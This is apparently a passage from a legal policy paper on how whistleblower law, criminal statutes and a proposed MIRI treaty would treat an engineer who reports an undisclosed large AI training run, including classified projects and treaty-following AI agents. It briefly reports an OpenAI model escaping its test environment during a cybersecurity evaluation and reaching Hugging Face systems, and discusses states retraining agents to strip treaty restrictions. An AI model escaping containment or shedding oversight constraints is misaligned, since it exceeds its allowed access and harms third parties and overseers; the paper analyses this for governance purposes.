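Suppose an engineer at an American AI company discovers that the company is using a cluster of 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train a model that its managers have not disclosed to any government. The training run will use 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, 20 times the limit in the MIRI draft. At the speed MIRI assumes for these chips, it will finish in about two weeks.

#### Under present law

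If she works in San Francisco, the run is probably legal. SB 53's safety rules apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, five times as many as this run uses. Even above that threshold, the statute does not require a company to announce a run before starting it. She could warn the state's attorney general of a catastrophic risk, but SB 53 would protect her only if managing such risks was part of her job and the model met the statute's definition. California also protects employees in general who report breaches of the law, but she has no breach to report.

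Under Grassley's bill she could tell Congress or the Justice Department that the model was a substantial and specific danger. To show this, she would need more than the size of the run, such as test results from a smaller version of the model or evidence that managers had cancelled its safety tests.

She would be in a much better position if she worked in the company's Paris office and the model was meant for European customers. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will be reached. If the company planned the run and deliberately missed that deadline, she could report the breach to the AI Office, and the directive would protect her.

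Her report might still come too late to stop the run. The office could take fourteen working days, almost three weeks, just to decide whether it can handle the case, and by then the company would have finished the model. If the company never meant to sell the model or use it for European customers, it could also argue that it did not have to notify the Commission.

#### Under the MIRI draft

Suppose that the United States has joined the MIRI agreement and Congress has passed the laws it requires. The run is illegal from the start, because it exceeds the limit and takes place outside a monitored facility. The engineer can report it anonymously to the treaty's coalition. Her confidentiality agreement is void insofar as it would prevent the report, and her employer is prohibited from retaliating.

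She would also need less evidence, because she would not have to persuade anyone that the model was dangerous. An unregistered cluster of this size would already be a violation, so the address of the building might be enough for an inspection.

An employee who reported a violation could still be punished for her own part in it, because the draft has no leniency for participants who come forward. If Congress had not passed laws implementing the treaty, the company could dismiss her and argue that the treaty bound only the government. The Supreme Court's decision in *Medellín* would support the company unless the treaty was self-executing.

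#### In a classified state project

Suppose instead that the company is training the model for the US defence department under a secret contract. SB 53 excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. But a federal statute protects employees of government contractors who report a substantial and specific danger, provided they report it to Congress, an inspector general, certain other American authorities or the people who handle misconduct at their own company. It does not protect reports to a foreign body, and it creates no new right to reveal classified information.

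If an employee reported a violation to the treaty's technical body, prosecutors could charge her under section 793 of title 18 of the US Code, which punishes giving national defence information to someone "not entitled to receive it" with up to ten years in prison. If she reported it to the Chinese government, as the MIRI draft would allow, she could face a charge under section 794, which carries a maximum of life imprisonment, or death in some cases. American courts have not accepted a public-interest defence to these charges.

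She could point out that a 2009 presidential order forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law. But section 793 applies to information relating to national defence, and a prosecutor does not have to prove that officials classified it properly. Her lawyers might also argue that the treaty overrides the older statute, because American courts normally apply whichever is later when a treaty and a statute conflict. That argument works only if the treaty is self-executing, and the Senate often declares that a treaty is not self-executing when approving it.

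To protect an employee who reports a violation, Congress would have to amend the secrecy laws before she spoke. It might agree to a narrow exception, because she can report an illegal training run without explaining how to repeat it. Inspectors need the location, the number of chips and the dates. An exception covering only those facts, and only reports to the treaty body, would keep the model's design secret and would not protect someone who sold that design to China. The location of a military data centre is sensitive, but the treaty would already require each government to disclose where its large clusters are.

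Asylum would help an AI developer's employee who reported a violation only if she got out of the country. She would also have a harder time finding a government willing to defend her. Foreign protests probably helped end the Russian case against Vil Mirzayanov, but few governments could put similar pressure on the United States or China.

### What an agreement between companies could do

AI companies might try to do some of this without waiting for a treaty. They could sign a contract that capped training runs, let in each other's auditors and forbade retaliation against staff. If one company broke it, the others could go to court for damages or an order to stop the run. The contract could also give employees an enforceable right against retaliation, so an engineer dismissed for reporting a violation might sue her employer.

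Such promises would matter because companies have used contracts to keep staff quiet. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing almost $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. A company can waive such agreements immediately, without anyone's permission.

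But a contract binds only the parties who consent to it, and it cannot take away anyone else's rights or powers. Only a state can make conduct a crime, because a prison sentence takes away liberty whether or not the offender agreed to the rule. Only a state can grant asylum, because that means admitting someone to its territory and refusing to hand her back. Companies could pay for the engineer's lawyer and flight, but they could not give her a visa or stop a prosecutor from charging her with revealing state secrets.

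Companies outside the agreement would also be free to continue their work. The signatories could themselves face prosecution, because American antitrust law makes some agreements between competitors to limit output a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. A court might well treat a genuine safety agreement more leniently, but cautious lawyers would want the government's approval first.

### An offence made of ordinary software engineering

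An engineer who starts an illegal training run may use the same commands and chips as for a legal one, and for the same purpose of making a more useful assistant. By contrast, a nerve agent made by a chemist has few innocent uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention separates lawful from unlawful work mainly by its purpose, which would not help much with training runs.

Definitions based on what a model can do have a different problem, which is that an engineer could not know in advance whether she was committing a crime. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, for example, would forbid AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, and nobody can be sure whether a model meets that description until it exists. Prosecutors may also apply a broad definition to minor offenses, as they did in *Bond v. United States*,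 the case about irritant chemicals on a door handle.

The best reply is to define the offence by the amount of computation, which engineers can estimate before they start. For most language models the total is roughly

FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens),

where parameters are the values that training adjusts and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. This is six times the MIRI limit but below the one in the American bill. Meta released a model of about that size in 2024, so under the MIRI draft the offence would cover work that was routine before the treaty.

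A numerical limit needs supporting rules. A company could split one large run into several smaller ones and combine the results, so the statute would have to count all runs that contribute to the same model together. Developers may also find more efficient methods that make models below the limit dangerous. The American bill would let the head of the new department adjust the threshold every year. That is reasonable for a licensing rule, but where the penalty is prison, engineers would need clear notice of each change and time to stop work.

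A numerical limit is much fairer to a defendant than a judgement about how intelligent a model is. The law could make it an offence to exceed the limit without a licence, so prosecutors would not have to prove that the model was dangerous. A rule that covers only release, like the one in the MONITOR Act, would not apply to an engineer whose model stayed inside the company.

### What one employee knew

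Hundreds of people may work on a large model without seeing the whole of it. One cleans data, another repairs network faults, and a third writes code that a dozen projects use. A manager who wanted to hide an illegal run could give each team only its own part and describe the job as several legal experiments. The directors of I.G. Farben and the trader Frans van Anraat were acquitted of the most serious charges against them, aggressive war and complicity in genocide respectively, partly because prosecutors could not prove what they knew.

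Software work leaves more records than most laboratory work. Scheduling systems log which chips ran which job and who started it. Engineers discuss their plans in written messages, and code repositories record the author of each change. Investigators who seize these records before anyone deletes them may learn what an engineer saw and when.

Somebody also has to approve the cost. The 16,000 chips in the example would be worth about $500 million at the price MIRI gives for 2025. A statute could require a named executive to sign a declaration of the computing power each large run will use, and make it a crime to sign a false one. Prosecutors would then only have to prove that the executive knew the figure was false. American law already requires the chief executives of listed companies to certify their financial reports, and those who knowingly certify false ones can go to prison.

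For everyone else, the criminal offence should require knowledge, or at least recklessness, as some provisions of the American bill do. A data engineer could then be prosecuted if she saw the real total and carried on, but not if she believed a plausible account of her work.

Protection for people who report should require much less. The EU directive covers "reasonable suspicions", so an engineer who has seen one part of a project can report what worries her. Investigators can then compare her account with other people's. If the law protected only people who knew that a violation had taken place, a manager could silence most of the staff by dividing up the work.

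### The risk to safety research

Criminal penalties could also frighten people whose work makes AI safer. Safety researchers sometimes deliberately build models that misbehave, and they test whether models can break into computers. Sayidali and colleagues describe a recent case in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the law held the evaluators criminally liable for such an incident, other developers might run fewer tests or avoid recording the results.

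Research on how models work may also suggest cheaper ways to train new ones. MIRI's draft restricts research on training methods, so a cautious scientist might abandon a useful project if unsure whether the restriction covers it.

Chemical weapons law lets laboratories hold small amounts of sarin for protective work. An AI statute could similarly exempt safety research below a set amount of computing power and require a licence above it. Many experiments would fall below that limit, since researchers can study much bad behaviour in small models. Some dangers may appear only in the largest models, so regulators would need to decide on licences quickly.

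The limit on size matters because any developer that wanted to train a forbidden model could say it needed the model for safety research. If the exemption had no size limit, a court would have to decide whether the developer was sincere.

The statute should also punish researchers for concealing an accident but not for the accident itself. They could then report an escape like the one at OpenAI without admitting to a crime, which would encourage them to keep testing and to tell the authorities what happened.

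### Fewer people who know

Citizen reporting is more likely to work when more people know about a violation. To extend Rotblat's argument, if each insider independently had a one per cent chance of reporting, at least one of 1,000 insiders would almost certainly report. The chance would be about 95 per cent with 300 insiders and about 40 per cent with 50. In practice colleagues influence one another, so these figures only illustrate the trend. MIRI already puts the number of people critical to the most advanced work at a few hundred.

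AI systems do a growing share of that work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than one per cent in February. OpenAI announced the same month, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

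The companies measured all this themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26 per cent. Anthropic's staff still supervised the work that Claude led. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, and more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security. An engineer who has stopped writing code may still review it and know exactly what it is for, so these figures do not show that the number of potential informants has fallen. But they do suggest that a government or company could eventually run a secret project with far fewer people.

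One response, proposed in *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, is to build AI agents that generally obey their users but refuse to take actions that break a designated treaty. Developers already train models to follow a written "constitution" or specification, and the treaty's text would serve a similar purpose. The article argues that this could make agreements on AI easier to reach, because governments would need less intrusive monitoring of one another.

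The AI agents would have to interpret the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* considers whether they could apply the general rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or whether states could write special rules and set up a body to settle disputes. The paper's proposal would not make the agents legal persons. If an agent broke the treaty, the state that deployed it would be responsible, under an updated reading of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility.

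Treaty-following agents could make a secret project considerably harder. A government that had replaced most of its engineers with such agents could not order them to train an illegal model, so it would have to bring back people who might reveal the project. The article presents the idea as promising only if it is technically and legally feasible. The article covers only agents that states deploy, so the private company in the example would fall outside it.

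The proposal also assumes that a state cannot switch to agents without the restriction. A state that meant to cheat could keep an unrestricted model or retrain a compliant one to remove the restriction. Other governments would need a way to check which model was running in a secret facility, and that would bring back some of the intrusive inspections the proposal is meant to avoid.

An agent that refuses to start the run but doesn't report it leaves the project's managers free to try another model. States could require agents to alert the treaty body as well, but few governments would install agents that report on them in their own military systems. Such an agent might also reveal real secrets if it misread an order.

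A more acceptable version would have each agent record its refusals in a log that the operator cannot alter and that inspectors can read when they visit. The log would give inspectors evidence without letting the agent contact anyone. But inspectors would still need a reason to visit, and if the site was undeclared, the tip might have to come from one of the few people who worked there.
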